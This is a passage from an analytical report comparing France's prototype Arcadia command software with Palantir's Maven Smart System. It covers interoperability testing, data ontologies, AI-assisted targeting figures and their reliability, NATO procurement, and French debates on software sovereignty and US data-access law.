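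A high pass rate would mean little without the list of partners. A system that passed 95 of 100 tests against three others built to the same design would have shown less compatibility than one that passed 70 of 100 against systems from 20 countries. The failures can be the most valuable part of the exercise if the developers then fix them.

Even a full set of results would not show how good Arcadia's advice is or how the software behaves under attack. The organisers laid eight kilometres of fibre-optic cable and six of copper, and supplied 1,200 kilowatts of power. If a French message reaches a Polish display over that network, the Polish system can read its format, but the same message may not arrive when sent from a wood over a jammed radio.

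Security is a good reason to withhold details, since a list of failed connections would interest an enemy, but countries can still disclose some information. On 30 July, Switzerland published an article about its participation in *CWIX 2026* (Sommer, 2026). France could at least name the spiral it tested against and say how many countries' systems exchanged data with Arcadia.

The French forces do not appear to have announced another trial for autumn 2026. Justel said in June that France had organised demonstrations for NATO, but these are weaker evidence than a test because the developers choose what to show.

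### Who complies with FMN

Justel said that Arcadia was designed to comply with FMN, unlike Palantir's Maven, and that several NATO countries, including France, had raised questions about working with Maven.

In response, Palantir claimed that Maven complied with the principles of FMN, and told Ruitenberg that the system had proven compliance with two NATO data-security standards, which the company called "key building blocks" of the framework. Martin O'Donnell, a spokesman for NATO's military headquarters in Europe (SHAPE), said that Maven was compatible and allowed interoperability, and that countries were free to choose their own systems. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs SHAPE's Task Force Maven, said that Maven was already integrated with more than ten NATO systems and that his team was working on "final certification across all FMN milestones".

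If David's team was still seeking final certification in June, as his answer indicates, Maven did not yet have it. Justel was therefore right if he meant that Maven had not completed the process, but he exaggerated if he meant that nobody had built any of the requirements into it.

Palantir's claim about FMN principles is the weakest of the replies. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, those principles include cost-effectiveness and reusing existing standards and equipment as much as possible. A company could follow both even if its software could not exchange messages with a French headquarters. The claim about data security is stronger because testers can check it. Palantir did not name the two standards, but they are probably STANAG 4774 and 4778. Passing tests against them would show that Maven can handle labels like the one on the French analyst's message, but not that it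 can exchange tracks or orders with a national system.

The ten connections are evidence that Maven can take in data from other software, but they link it to NATO's systems, and Justel was speaking for a country that wants to connect its own. They could also be individual adaptors, which break when someone updates the software at either end. According to Janes, NATO's operations command has said that Maven can draw on "older systems, third-party apps, and even custom solutions". This is useful to a headquarters with a lot of old software, but it differs from asking everyone to follow the same standard.

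France had some grounds for its doubts. Janes also reported that Maven would not be officially tested alongside the other systems at CWIX 2025, for technical reasons, and that an official hoped it would be more involved in 2026. The training centre and Allied Command Transformation do not mention Maven in their accounts of the 2026 exercise.

Maven reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, in the last week of CWIX. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that it had met all the requirements of NATO's operations command and received full security accreditation for classified networks. David said that this authorised its use for "everything, including exercises, missions and activities". In August, the Joint Warfare Centre used a slightly narrower term in the title of *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*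 (2026).

Neither full operational capability nor accreditation amounts to Federated Mission Networking (FMN) certification. Full operational capability means that the customer has what it ordered, and accreditation means that NATO's security authorities allow the software to handle classified information. A system could have both and still be unable to update a track on a French display.

By early December 2026, neither side appears to have announced FMN certification for its system. Maven is ahead in practice, because NATO staff already use it on classified networks with live connections to other software. Arcadia may have the better design for FMN, but while it is described as "designed to comply", France has offered no test result showing that it does.

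A French corps under NATO command would have to exchange data with Maven in any case. Britain has the same problem, and according to UNDEF, Justel said London was discussing how to connect its own planned system. CWIX is held every year, so the 2027 exercise should let France test Arcadia directly with Maven before the September exercises, for which Desmeulles hopes to have Arcadia.

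## Palantir's military platforms compared with Arcadia

If engineers connect Arcadia to Maven in 2027, they will learn whether the two systems can exchange data, but not which is more useful to a headquarters. Far more information is public about Maven than about Arcadia, but most of it comes from people who built, bought or used the software, so it needs the same caution as the French generals' briefings.

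### What Palantir sells to armed forces

Palantir makes software that brings together an organisation's scattered data so that people can search, analyse and act on it. Its products overlap, and customers often use several at once.

Gotham, the oldest, is for intelligence agencies, police forces and armies. Analysts use it to look for people, places and events and trace the connections between them. In an early brochure, Palantir offers to import spreadsheets, emails and seized media, and to search "pocket litter", the scraps of paper that soldiers find on a prisoner.

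Foundry does a similar job for companies and public bodies, which use it to combine their data and build their own applications. The Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects language models to that data, so users can ask questions in ordinary language and get answers drawn from the organisation's own records.

The Maven Smart System is a military application built on this general software. The Washington think tank CSIS saw unpublished Palantir documents that describe it as "powered by the Palantir Platform". CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists six basic capabilities from those documents: managing the picture of the battlefield, managing targets, planning and carrying out operations, detecting objects in images, generative AI, and help deciding which intelligence the United States may disclose to allies. The language-model tools include one for asking questions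 about uploaded documents and another for building assistants. These tools overlap with what the French Army says Berthier does.

### How the ontology links records

In software, an ontology is a model of the things an organisation deals with and how they relate to one another. Palantir's *Ontology building* describes the company's own ontology as a layer on top of a customer's datasets that connects them to their real-world counterparts. Its basic unit is an object, such as a vehicle or a bridge. An object has properties, such as a position, and links to other objects. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* also defines action types, sets of changes that users can make to objects and links. Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?* calls objects the "nouns" and actions the "verbs".

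In the example of the division defending a river, the staff might start with four records in four different programs.

| Record | Where the staff keep it | What it becomes in the ontology |
|---|---|---|
| 14 vehicles at 06:10, with coordinates | Drone system | A sighting, linked to a road and to an enemy unit |
| Radio transmission at 06:05 | Signals database | Another sighting, linked to the same unit with less confidence |
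| Bridge, load limit 60 tonnes | Engineers' spreadsheet | A place, with the limit as a property |
| 18 anti-tank missiles at 05:40 | Supply report | A stock report, linked to a friendly company |

Once somebody has mapped these records, an officer can click on the bridge and see which enemy unit is approaching, which company could stop it and how many missiles that company had at 05:40. Palantir's defence ontology handles supplies in roughly this way, storing each count as a separate event linked to the item and the unit holding it. An officer can see how old the figure is if the screen shows it.

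One category can also contain another. In the version that Palantir offers to outside developers, a unit is a kind of organisation, so a program that searches for organisations also finds units and task forces without extra code.

None of this is unique to Palantir. Databases have linked records through shared identifiers since the 1970s, and Arcadia must have a similar model, although French officers have not described it. Most of the labour goes into the mapping, where somebody has to decide, for example, that "2 Bn", "2nd Battalion" and a numerical code all mean the same unit. A mistake can make one battalion appear twice on the map.

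The mapping may also account for much of Maven's speed. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven at its start, as saying that analysts used to spend 3% of their time on analysis and 97% on gathering data. By those figures, a ten-hour day included 18 minutes of analysis. Software that removed nine-tenths of the gathering would cut the day's work to about 76 minutes, almost eight times faster, even if nobody analysed anything more quickly or accurately. Cukor's percentages are surely rough, and he was describing the problem his own project set out to solve. But they suggest that an army could gain a lot from Arcadia's data layer even if its AI models were ordinary.

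In *La capture silencieuse*, French colonel Bruno de San Nicolas sees the ontology as the point where a headquarters loses its independence. He does not name the system he is criticising, but his footnotes cite a history of Project Maven. He argues that whatever the supplier has not modelled gradually stops existing for the commander. For instance, if the model of a road has no property for "evacuation route", the system has no place to record a mayor's message about buses.

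He is right about the risk, but a French ontology would have gaps too. French officers could, however, order a change themselves, as long as the ministry controlled the model. When they changed supplier, they would need to export the links and actions along with the records, or they would get back the four separate lists they started with.

### From a detection to a proposed target

According to CSIS's account of the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around an object and a person reviews the label. A user can then select the object as a target, and Maven lists the aircraft, guns or other weapons that could attack it, with figures such as time to strike, distance and fuel needed. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this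 used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

An algorithm in Maven also ranks the weapons that could strike a target. Suppose a howitzer could hit an enemy column in four minutes, an armed drone in 11 and a jet in 25. The howitzer comes first if the software ranks them by time, but the drone may come first if it ranks them by expected harm to a nearby village. Whoever chooses the criterion is making a military judgement, which an officer in a hurry may not notice.

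In an NPR interview reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, the reporter Katrina Manson said that Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, could help with everything short of approving a target, including planning courses of action and pairing weapons with targets.

Manson, who wrote a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the system's developers counted six points in the decision cycle at which a human acted. With Maven, computers took over at three of them, and at another the human became a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, before the developers added much of the current language-model software.

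### From a Pentagon project to NATO

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to the drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Cukor, who had known Palantir since 2009, then asked the company to build a display that would show operators all their data. Palantir spent about six months developing a pilot in competition with other companies. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, which he disputes.

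Maven's early software was poor. American forces tried the first algorithms in Somalia, where the boxes flickered because the program processed each video frame separately. Analysts soon stopped using it, but returned to it after Maven's staff had worked alongside them. Opinion began to change when an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom nobody had seen. Manson told Hendrix that the software was "still extremely shonky for years after that". French officers who present Arcadia as equivalent to Maven are therefore comparing their prototype with a product that took most of a decade to mature.

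American forces used Maven in real operations well before the war in Iran. An article on a DeepLearning.AI website, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, mentions its use to identify vessels in the Red Sea, rocket launchers in Yemen and possible targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The article's anonymous sources said the United States also used it to help Ukraine locate Russian equipment.

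Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year contract would give Maven to thousands of users at five American combatant commands. Manson said that every combatant command was using it by April 2026. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, wrote that Maven would become a "program of record". This would give it its own place in the Pentagon's budget and make it much harder to drop. Feinberg also moved Maven to the Pentagon's digital and AI office.

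NATO bought its version of Palantir's Maven in March 2025 without holding a competition. A NATO representative told Rozouvan that the software was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations" (*NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). That is a reason to move quickly, but without rival bids NATO could not directly compare price or design. Rozouvan later reported that the command responsible for the Atlantic would start integrating the system in April or May 2026 (*NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

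Individual countries have followed. Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). The Netherlands was still evaluating the system in July, according to a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, summarised in *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (Kort.news, 2026). Britain has bought Palantir software more broadly.

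| Buyer | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ceiling above $1 billion since May 2025 | Palantir's contract for Project Maven, which has included the Maven Smart System since autumn 2025 |
| United States | $2.3 billion requested for fiscal year 2027 | The Maven Smart System together with another programme, the Joint Fires Network |
| United Kingdom | £240.6 million, April 2026 to March 2029 | Palantir software across the defence ministry |
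| NATO | Undisclosed | NATO Maven |

These amounts are not prices for comparable products. A ceiling is the most the government may order under a contract, and a budget request is money Congress has yet to approve. The British figure, from a UK Ministry of Defence contract notice, averages about £80 million a year. It may be the best available indication of what a large European country pays Palantir, but the agreement covers more than Maven. Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability* confirms that the parties did not disclose the terms of NATO's purchase.

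The number of users is also partly a guess. The American system reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025, and Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months. CSIS applied that rate for a year to estimate roughly 80,000 users. Nobody appears to have published a count, or said how many people use the software every day.

### What the target figures count

The best-known claim about Maven is that computer vision raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models then raised it to 5,000. CSIS traces the claim to an anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), who spoke to Manson for her book. The NGA produced Maven's computer-vision models, so the official was describing the agency's own work. De San Nicolas attributes the figures to the supplier, which appears to be wrong, and credits the book to another journalist,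 but he rightly asks what "target" means in these figures.

Other accounts have not settled the question. GZERO Media (2026), Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* and AIChief's *Military's AI long before Claude's boom* repeat similar numbers but describe them with different verbs.

| Account | Targets a day | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| GZERO Media | About 1,000, then 5,000 | Maven can "process" them |
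| De San Nicolas | Under 100, then 1,000, then 5,000 | Computer vision identifies them, later with help from language models |
| Sandboxx | Up to 1,000, with no period clearly given | Maven can "nominate" them |
| AIChief | Under 100, then 1,000, then up to 5,000 | American forces can strike them |

A briefing could use "targets a day" for any of six very different numbers. Suppose the software draws boxes around 5,000 objects in one day. Analysts confirm that 2,000 are military vehicles, but many appear in several images, so there are only 900 different vehicles. The staff propose 300 for attack, commanders approve 120, and aircraft and artillery hit 80. These numbers are invented, but the count would shrink in much the same way between detection and strike at a real headquarters.

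The claim is also hard to reconcile with earlier American air campaigns. CSIS writes that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before Maven. But NPR, in its introduction to an interview with Manson that Stealth Edit Watch also reproduced, describes those strikes as nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq. If so, American forces struck more than 500 targets in a comparable period 14 years before Project Maven began. The "under 100" must count something narrower, perhaps targets that a staff found and prepared on the same day. Planners had probably also prepared most of the first day's targets in Iran beforehand, so that day's total is weak evidence of how fast Maven finds new ones.

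*The world this wiki*, a personal website and therefore a weak source, quotes a much lower figure from an unnamed European general, who saw the number of targets rise from ten a day to 300, with a goal of 3,000. It also reports a classified American study in which Maven let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people. The widely quoted comparison from the 18th Airborne Corps, 20 people instead of 2,000, implies a hundredth. Both could be true, because planning a war and running one targeting cell are different jobs, but the evidence doesn't support a hundredfold saving for a whole headquarters.

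Maven probably makes targeting much faster, because users in different organisations describe the same change and the reason for it is clear. Nobody has published how often the faster process picks the wrong target.

### The controversy over Iran

The war in Iran made that omission urgent. US Central Command said it had hit more than 12,000 targets by early April 2026, and that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. It did not name Maven, but Manson told Hendrix she had separate reporting that Maven was the system in use, with Claude inside it. She also cautioned that AI may not explain the number of strikes, since the United States had plenty of aircraft and missiles and had bombed countries on a large scale before.

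On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school, according to NPR's introduction. AIChief, which rewrites other outlets' reporting, gives a death toll of more than 150. The strike became central to the argument about AI targeting, but these accounts do not show that Maven or Claude selected the school. No official inquiry appears to have reported publicly on whether either system played any part.

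The mistake could have had several causes. A detector might have mislabeled a building, an old record might still have listed it as a barracks, somebody might have entered the wrong coordinates, or an officer might have approved a target without looking at a recent image. An ontology can make an old record more dangerous, because an object with a name, a symbol and a dozen links looks equally reliable whether someone last checked it yesterday or ten years ago. Supporters of Maven reply that the system tags all data, so investigators can reconstruct who relied on what. That would be an advantage over telephone calls and printouts, but the public benefits only if the military releases the findings.

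Jessica Dorsey, a university lecturer quoted by Kort.news, considers the speed itself worrying, pointing to 5,000 targets hit in 96 hours, an average of 1,250 a day. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", while Manson told GZERO Media that the process was moving so fast that the ability to cross-check was eroding. Neither CSIS nor Manson offers error rates to support these claims.

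Without that evidence, arithmetic supports Dorsey's caution. If 2% of targets are mistakes, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes two mistakes a day, and one that strikes 1,000 makes 20. To keep the number at two, the faster force would have to cut its error rate to 0.2%. That is possible, since staff with better data may make fewer mistakes, but confirming it would require measuring the error rate.

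More strikes do not necessarily win a war. Manson noted in April that the United States had not yet achieved its stated aims in Iran, and cited former defence secretary Jim Mattis's remark that targetry was no substitute for strategy.

The controversy also affects Arcadia. General Desmeulles promised an equivalent of Maven in the same month, and Ruitenberg's report of the briefing mentioned the concerns about speed, accountability and civilian harm in Iran. French officers have since criticised Maven for being American and for its architecture, but have said little about whether they want the same speed.

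### NATO Maven and Arcadia side by side

The American forces' experience in Iran belongs to the American Maven, not to NATO's. The table compares Arcadia only with the NATO version.

| | NATO Maven | Arcadia |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Shared picture, search across intelligence and logistics data, targeting, planning, writing exercise scenarios | Collecting and interpreting battlefield data, turning decisions into orders; full list unknown |
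| Maturity | Fully operational since June 2026 | Prototype; service not expected before the end of 2027 |
| Deployment | NATO operational commands and training centres; behaviour without a connection unknown | Data hubs at French command posts; number unknown |
| AI models | Language models and other AI applications; suppliers not confirmed | Mistral is a partner; whether Berthier is included is unknown |
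| Openness | Other companies' tools already run on it | Promised; owner of the interfaces unknown |
| Ownership | Palantir's software | Unknown for the code; no company is to have exclusive ownership of the data |
| Cost | Undisclosed | Reportedly billions of euros; no public budget |
| Operational record | Daily use and exercises; use in combat unknown | Two French-reported exercises and CWIX; no published results |

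Maven is clearly more mature than Arcadia. Even de San Nicolas, who wants Europe to move away from Maven, concedes that it performs well and that no sovereign alternative is as operationally mature.

NATO has less evidence for the benefits of NATO Maven than its confidence in the product suggests. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes Maven as a "digital backbone and day-to-day workbench" for the staff who run exercises. Maven can draft a storyline and the incidents that participants must deal with, and propose how the opposing force would respond to an allied move. During the exercise Loyal Leda 2026, a small team gave an AI agent the reference documents and used it to help generate events. In May 2026, more than a year after the purchase, two NATO training centres were still preparing a plan to compare the old way of working with the new.

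Most of the proposed measures count time, workload or the amount of material produced. Expert reviewers will also judge the quality of the incidents and whether the opponent's moves are credible, which is more useful. France could copy that arrangement for Arcadia at little cost. France and Germany agreed to study a "digital backbone" two months after a NATO command used the same phrase for a Palantir product.

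Palantir can already show results on openness, while France has only promised it for Arcadia. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) explains that staff can customise Maven's interface and add analytical tools from other suppliers while everyone works from the same data. The military communications association AFCEA reported that a NATO innovation programme had chosen ten European prototypes from 425 applications to integrate into Maven.

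A company can open its platform to outside tools without making the platform replaceable. The ten European prototypes depend on Palantir's data model, and each one gives NATO another reason to keep the platform. *Europe at the Deftech Crossroads* (Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026) argues that companies such as Palantir captured the value in this overlay after the armed forces had worked out the technical integration and data sharing beneath it. General Justel has promised more openness for Arcadia, but if Thales or a competitor ends up controlling the base, Arcadia will be like Maven, open to outside tools but not replaceable.

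The American system has also had a dependence problem, with its language model. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Claude powered Maven's language tools. In 2026 the company refused to accept "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. TNW reported in October that an appeals court had upheld the designation and that Anthropic had asked for a rehearing.

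Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that replacing a model on classified systems took a lot of work. The Pentagon depended on one supplier even though it is a powerful customer and was buying from an American company. France would be in a similar position if Arcadia worked only with Mistral's models. It is not known which language models NATO Maven uses, so the dispute's effect on the alliance is also unknown.

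The costs cannot be compared, because NATO has not published the price of its Maven system and it is unclear what is covered by the billions for Arcadia reported in La Lettre's *Thales : Patrice Caine joue son va-tout pour capter les milliards* (2026). Seyfferth's *Palantir versichert Europa* (2026) reports that Palantir has said neither it nor the US government could switch NATO Maven off. American law may still create other kinds of dependence.

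### Two French claims about Maven

Justel's claim that Maven is centralised combines two ideas, that it has one shared model of the data and that it stores the data in one place. A system can have a shared model and still keep copies of the data on many servers. Palantir's documents support the claim of a shared model. *The Ontology system* describes bringing disparate sources together into coherent objects and links. In Maven documents quoted by CSIS, Palantir promises a "live, synchronized view of the Battlespace".

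The documents do not establish where the servers are or what a command post can do when it loses its link. No system, including Arcadia, can provide a live, synchronised view to both halves of a divided network, so the phrase must describe normal conditions. Palantir also markets Apollo, software for installing and updating its products at many separate sites, including some with poor connections. Apollo shows that the company can build for such sites, but not that NATO has paid for this capability.

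Other evidence is mixed. ThreatCluster's *NATO Integrates AI-Powered Solutions to Enhance Military Intelligence* (2026), an automated news digest, reports that Maven runs on Amazon's cloud, which fits Justel's description. But Amazon also supplies servers that customers can keep on their own premises, and Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde describe Project Maven's approach as gradually moving some analysis towards the sensors and platforms themselves. Justel may well be right about the version NATO staff use, since it serves large, fixed headquarters, but he has not shown that Maven could not work in any other way. NATO could test its version by disconnecting a headquarters for a day and publishing a list of the functions that still worked.

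According to UNDEF, he also said that NATO's version had different databases and functions from the American one and "certainly not the same performance". The two versions almost certainly do differ, since NCIA describes the NATO product as customised and the American system draws on data that Washington does not share with every ally. Manson counted 179 data sources at US Central Command alone in 2024.

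The claim about performance is plausible but unproven. Justel did not say whether he meant speed, accuracy or the number of targets, and Palantir does not appear to have published a comparison of the two versions. The European general's figure of 300 targets a day, compared with the American 1,000, does not confirm the claim, because it is unclear whether the general meant NATO Maven or whether the two figures measure the same thing.

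Even if the claim is true, it is a weaker argument for Arcadia than it seems. If NATO Maven performs worse because it has less data, French software would not fix that, and Arcadia would probably start with even fewer data sources. France would benefit only if the gap came from features Palantir left out of the NATO version, or if French units had good data they were unwilling to put into an American product.

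### Rivals that may have to connect

Palantir's offer to integrate Maven with Arcadia costs the company little and suits its business, because Maven becomes more useful with every source it can read. Integration would also suit a French corps under NATO command. There is a precedent in Safran.AI, one of Arcadia's partners, whose algorithms for analysing satellite images were among the products integrated with Maven after a NATO industry day in November 2025, according to ThreatCluster.

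If a French drone films an enemy column and Arcadia sends the track to Maven, somebody has to translate it from Arcadia's ontology into Maven's. Arcadia might store the column as one object with 14 vehicles, while Maven requires a unit with a parent organisation that nobody has yet identified. Shared NATO formats solve only part of this problem.

Sending the track back is riskier. If Maven returns the same track under a new number, Arcadia may treat it as an independent sighting. The French staff would then see two sources for the column when there is only one drone, and might approve a strike they would otherwise have questioned. To prevent this, both systems have to preserve the identity of the original sensor through every exchange. The rule is simple to write down, but the two suppliers would have to test it together.

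Connected in this way, the systems would complement each other, with NATO's headquarters using Maven and French headquarters using Arcadia. They would still compete for every army that has yet to choose a system. Justel said France planned to propose Arcadia to its European partners. He summarised what they told him as "we've kind of gone with Maven because there's no choice", and said they would prefer a European alternative if one existed.

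Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had attended the signing of a letter of intent in Poland by December 2025, according to Defense News' *Awash with defense cash, Poland rolls out red carpet* (2025). France brought Arcadia to Bydgoszcz in June 2026, and in November Poland signed for Maven. Poland could hardly have bought Arcadia, which was a prototype, so the decision is not evidence about Arcadia's quality. But one of the divisional headquarters under Desmeulles's command in the Orion 26 exercise was Polish. In a war like the one in that scenario, a French corps using Arcadia could have to work with Maven users both at NATO's headquarters above it and in the Polish division below it.

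## What sovereignty means for military software

A French corps may have to exchange data with Maven users above and below it, so its sovereignty can't mean needing nobody, and French officials mostly accept this. The deputy Aurélien Saintoul, presenting a report he wrote with François Cormier-Bouligeon on France's military dependence on other countries, quoted a saying from the French forces that sovereignty is "the ambition of solitude", and added that solitude was not a plan. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), the two deputies divide sovereignty into the freedom to assess a situation, to decide and to act. France has traditionally prioritised the freedom to act, with its own tanks, fighters and submarines. It depends most on other countries for assessing and deciding, which Arcadia is meant to support.

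General Luzeaux of NATO's transformation command told an Assemblée nationale inquiry in March 2026 that no country was truly sovereign over a whole value chain, and that the important thing was to choose one's dependencies. In an interview published by the Ministère des Armées, AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, similarly considers it unrealistic to produce everything in France, but wants the ministry to master AI technologies well enough to do the work itself if it lost access to them.

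### Five tests

That aim is sensible but hard to check. Splitting "sovereign" into five questions helps, because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

- **Who can read the data?** Anyone with an administrator's account and the encryption keys can, whoever owns the data on paper.
- **Whose law binds the supplier?** A government can give orders to companies on its territory, and often to their foreign subsidiaries.
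- **Who can switch the system off?** A supplier can do it at once by closing a remote service, or slowly by withholding updates.
- **Who can inspect and change the code?** A buyer without the source code has to take the supplier's word for what the program does.
- **Who makes the chips and AI models underneath?** These can come from another country even if the application is domestic.

If the French Army ran a Palantir product on its own server in a locked room, with no outside connection, outsiders would find it hard to read the data or switch the software off. But the product's maker would still be subject to American law, and France would have little control over the code. In the DW video *Europe's answer to Palantir?* (Koschyk and Joslyn, 2026), the cybersecurity expert Dennis-Kenji Kipker criticises Palantir's "black box" design. A French product hosted by Amazon would have the opposite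 problem, because French law would bind its maker but an American company would hold the data.

Many real products are mixed. Thales runs a cloud service called S3NS, for example, on Google's technology.

### What the CLOUD Act allows

French critics of American software often cite the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. It requires service providers under US jurisdiction to produce customers' data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the servers are abroad. Investigators need a criminal case and either a warrant or a judge's authorisation. But neither the customer nor a European court has to be told about the request, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026), the report of a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence.

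The Act does not let American intelligence agencies browse foreign data or give anyone the power to switch a system off. It is also of little use against a company that neither holds the data nor has access to it. Suppose American investigators want a French division's drone footage. A warrant served on Palantir will produce nothing if the footage is on an Army server that Palantir's staff cannot access, but it may work if Palantir runs the server remotely.

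Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act matters more to armies than a law about criminal investigations, because it is much more likely to be used against a foreign general. It allows the US government to monitor the communications of foreigners outside the United States for national security purposes, with the help of American service providers. Two senior officials can authorise this for up to a year. A court reviews the programme as a whole, not each target, and the companies are not allowed to tell their customers.

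Chatelain reports that Microsoft received 5,587 US government requests about its users in the second half of 2025. Of these, 115, or about 2%, sought content stored outside the United States. In response to three warrants, Microsoft disclosed such content belonging to companies, one of them European. The company says it has never given a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, but its legal affairs director in France told senators under oath that he could not guarantee it never would.

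These numbers are small, but they leave out most of what an army would worry about. The three disclosures cover content, not metadata such as who wrote to whom, and companies may publish the number of national security requests only in wide ranges. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems told the inquiry that the two American laws together gave Washington "total access" to data in American companies' hands. That overstates the CLOUD Act, which requires a case and a judge, but it is closer to the truth for foreigners under Section 702.

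Encryption offers only limited protection. Vincent Strubel, head of France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explained that a cloud service needs the key to process the data, so the provider can access both. Newer chips can process data in a sealed area that even the provider's administrators should be unable to open, but Strubel does not yet consider this technique reliable enough or widely usable. Keeping the servers in a ministry building with staff the ministry has cleared is a simpler protection.

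### The case for a French system

French officials argue that command data are vital, that a foreign supplier or its government could read the data or cut off access, and that a domestic system removes the danger.

Command data are sensitive, and even routine records can reveal plans when combined. An enemy who knew which bridges a division was repairing and where it was sending fuel could guess where it meant to attack. But France has less to hide from Washington in a NATO war than the argument suggests. A French corps would send its picture of the battlefield to a higher headquarters with many American officers, and an American colonel directs the team that runs NATO Maven. France also depends entirely on the United States for early warning of ballistic missiles, according to Theatrum Belli's *Les dépendances militaires de la France vis-à-vis de l'étranger (rapport parlementaire)*, a summary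 of the two deputies' report. Secrecy from the Americans matters more when France acts alone or against Washington's wishes.

The danger of a cut-off is easier to demonstrate. Saintoul recalled that France had brief supply interruptions after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the company suspended access to both. Chatelain dates this to 12 July, which must be a mistake, because the inquiry adopted its report on 8 July and Le Grand Continent's *Qu'est-ce que ChapsVision, l'entreprise française retenue par Paris pour remplacer Palantir ?* (2026) already mentioned the order on 16 June.

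A supplier itself can also threaten to cut off service. Saintoul opened his presentation with Elon Musk's boast that Ukraine's whole front line would collapse if he turned off Starlink, his satellite internet service.

Suppliers offer contractual protection against a shutdown. Amazon promises customers of its European "sovereign cloud" 12 months' notice before ending a service, and Google has offered to hand over its code if it has to stop. Microsoft's president in France called a shutdown "suicidal" for a company with so much invested in Europe. Palantir, as Seyfferth reported, says that neither it nor Washington could switch off NATO Maven. Chatelain replies that a presidential order could override a notice clause. That is probably right, so a contract protects customers well if a supplier changes its mind but poorly if the supplier's government intervenes.

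Hosting under national control is a much better safeguard. If the software runs on a French server, needs no contact with the supplier and has a licence that doesn't expire, nobody in America can stop it by remote command. Without the supplier's updates, though, it will gradually become outdated. A Microsoft executive told the inquiry that a cloud without updates would take some multiple of six months to become seriously risky. Damien Lucas, who runs the French cloud company Scaleway, was sceptical of such claims because his own firm makes 72 updates a day. Both men had a commercial interest in the question. A closed military network should last longer than a public cloud, since fewer attackers can reach it, but its users would still need new software for each new drone or NATO standard.

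A French headquarters with locally hosted American software would probably have months, not minutes, to find a replacement. That might be enough in a short crisis, but it would not be enough in a long war, because replacing a data layer takes years.

Saintoul also worries about a kind of dependence that no hosting arrangement would fix. He told the committee that once NATO staffs shared habits and standards built around Maven, acting independently could become extremely difficult. An officer who has planned every exercise in one program will struggle to work without it, even if nobody threatens to cut off access.

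The claim that a domestic system removes the danger is the weakest part of the case, because a French supplier can go bankrupt, raise its prices or sell itself to a foreign buyer. The inquiry proposed that the state hold "golden shares", which usually carry a veto, in Mistral AI and ChapsVision, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* (2026).

American pressure can also affect French companies. After the United States placed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, Google closed its services to him. He told the inquiry that two French insurance companies had also stopped reimbursing his medical bills, although the payments had no connection with the United States. He thought they were protecting their American business. Thales and Airbus, two of Arcadia's partners, also do business in the United States.

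A domestic system could also be worse at the job, and soldiers would face the consequences every day, whether or not a cut-off ever came. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, makes a version of this argument. TNW reports that he compared German objections to Palantir with talk of witchcraft and said the company's software had proved itself on every serious battlefield.

Suppose a staff can properly handle 100 reports an hour with a foreign tool, 80 with a French one, and 40 by hand if the foreign tool stops working. If the probability of a cut-off is *p*, the foreign tool averages 100 − 60*p* reports an hour, which is better than the French one as long as *p* is below one third. These figures are invented, but they show that a fairly small gap in quality can outweigh a fairly large risk.

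The risk depends on the war, however. It is close to zero if French and American troops are defending Poland together, and it could be well above one third in an operation that Washington opposes. This is a good argument for France to have its own system to fall back on, but a much weaker one for every NATO member to give up Maven.

### Two intelligence services choose ChapsVision

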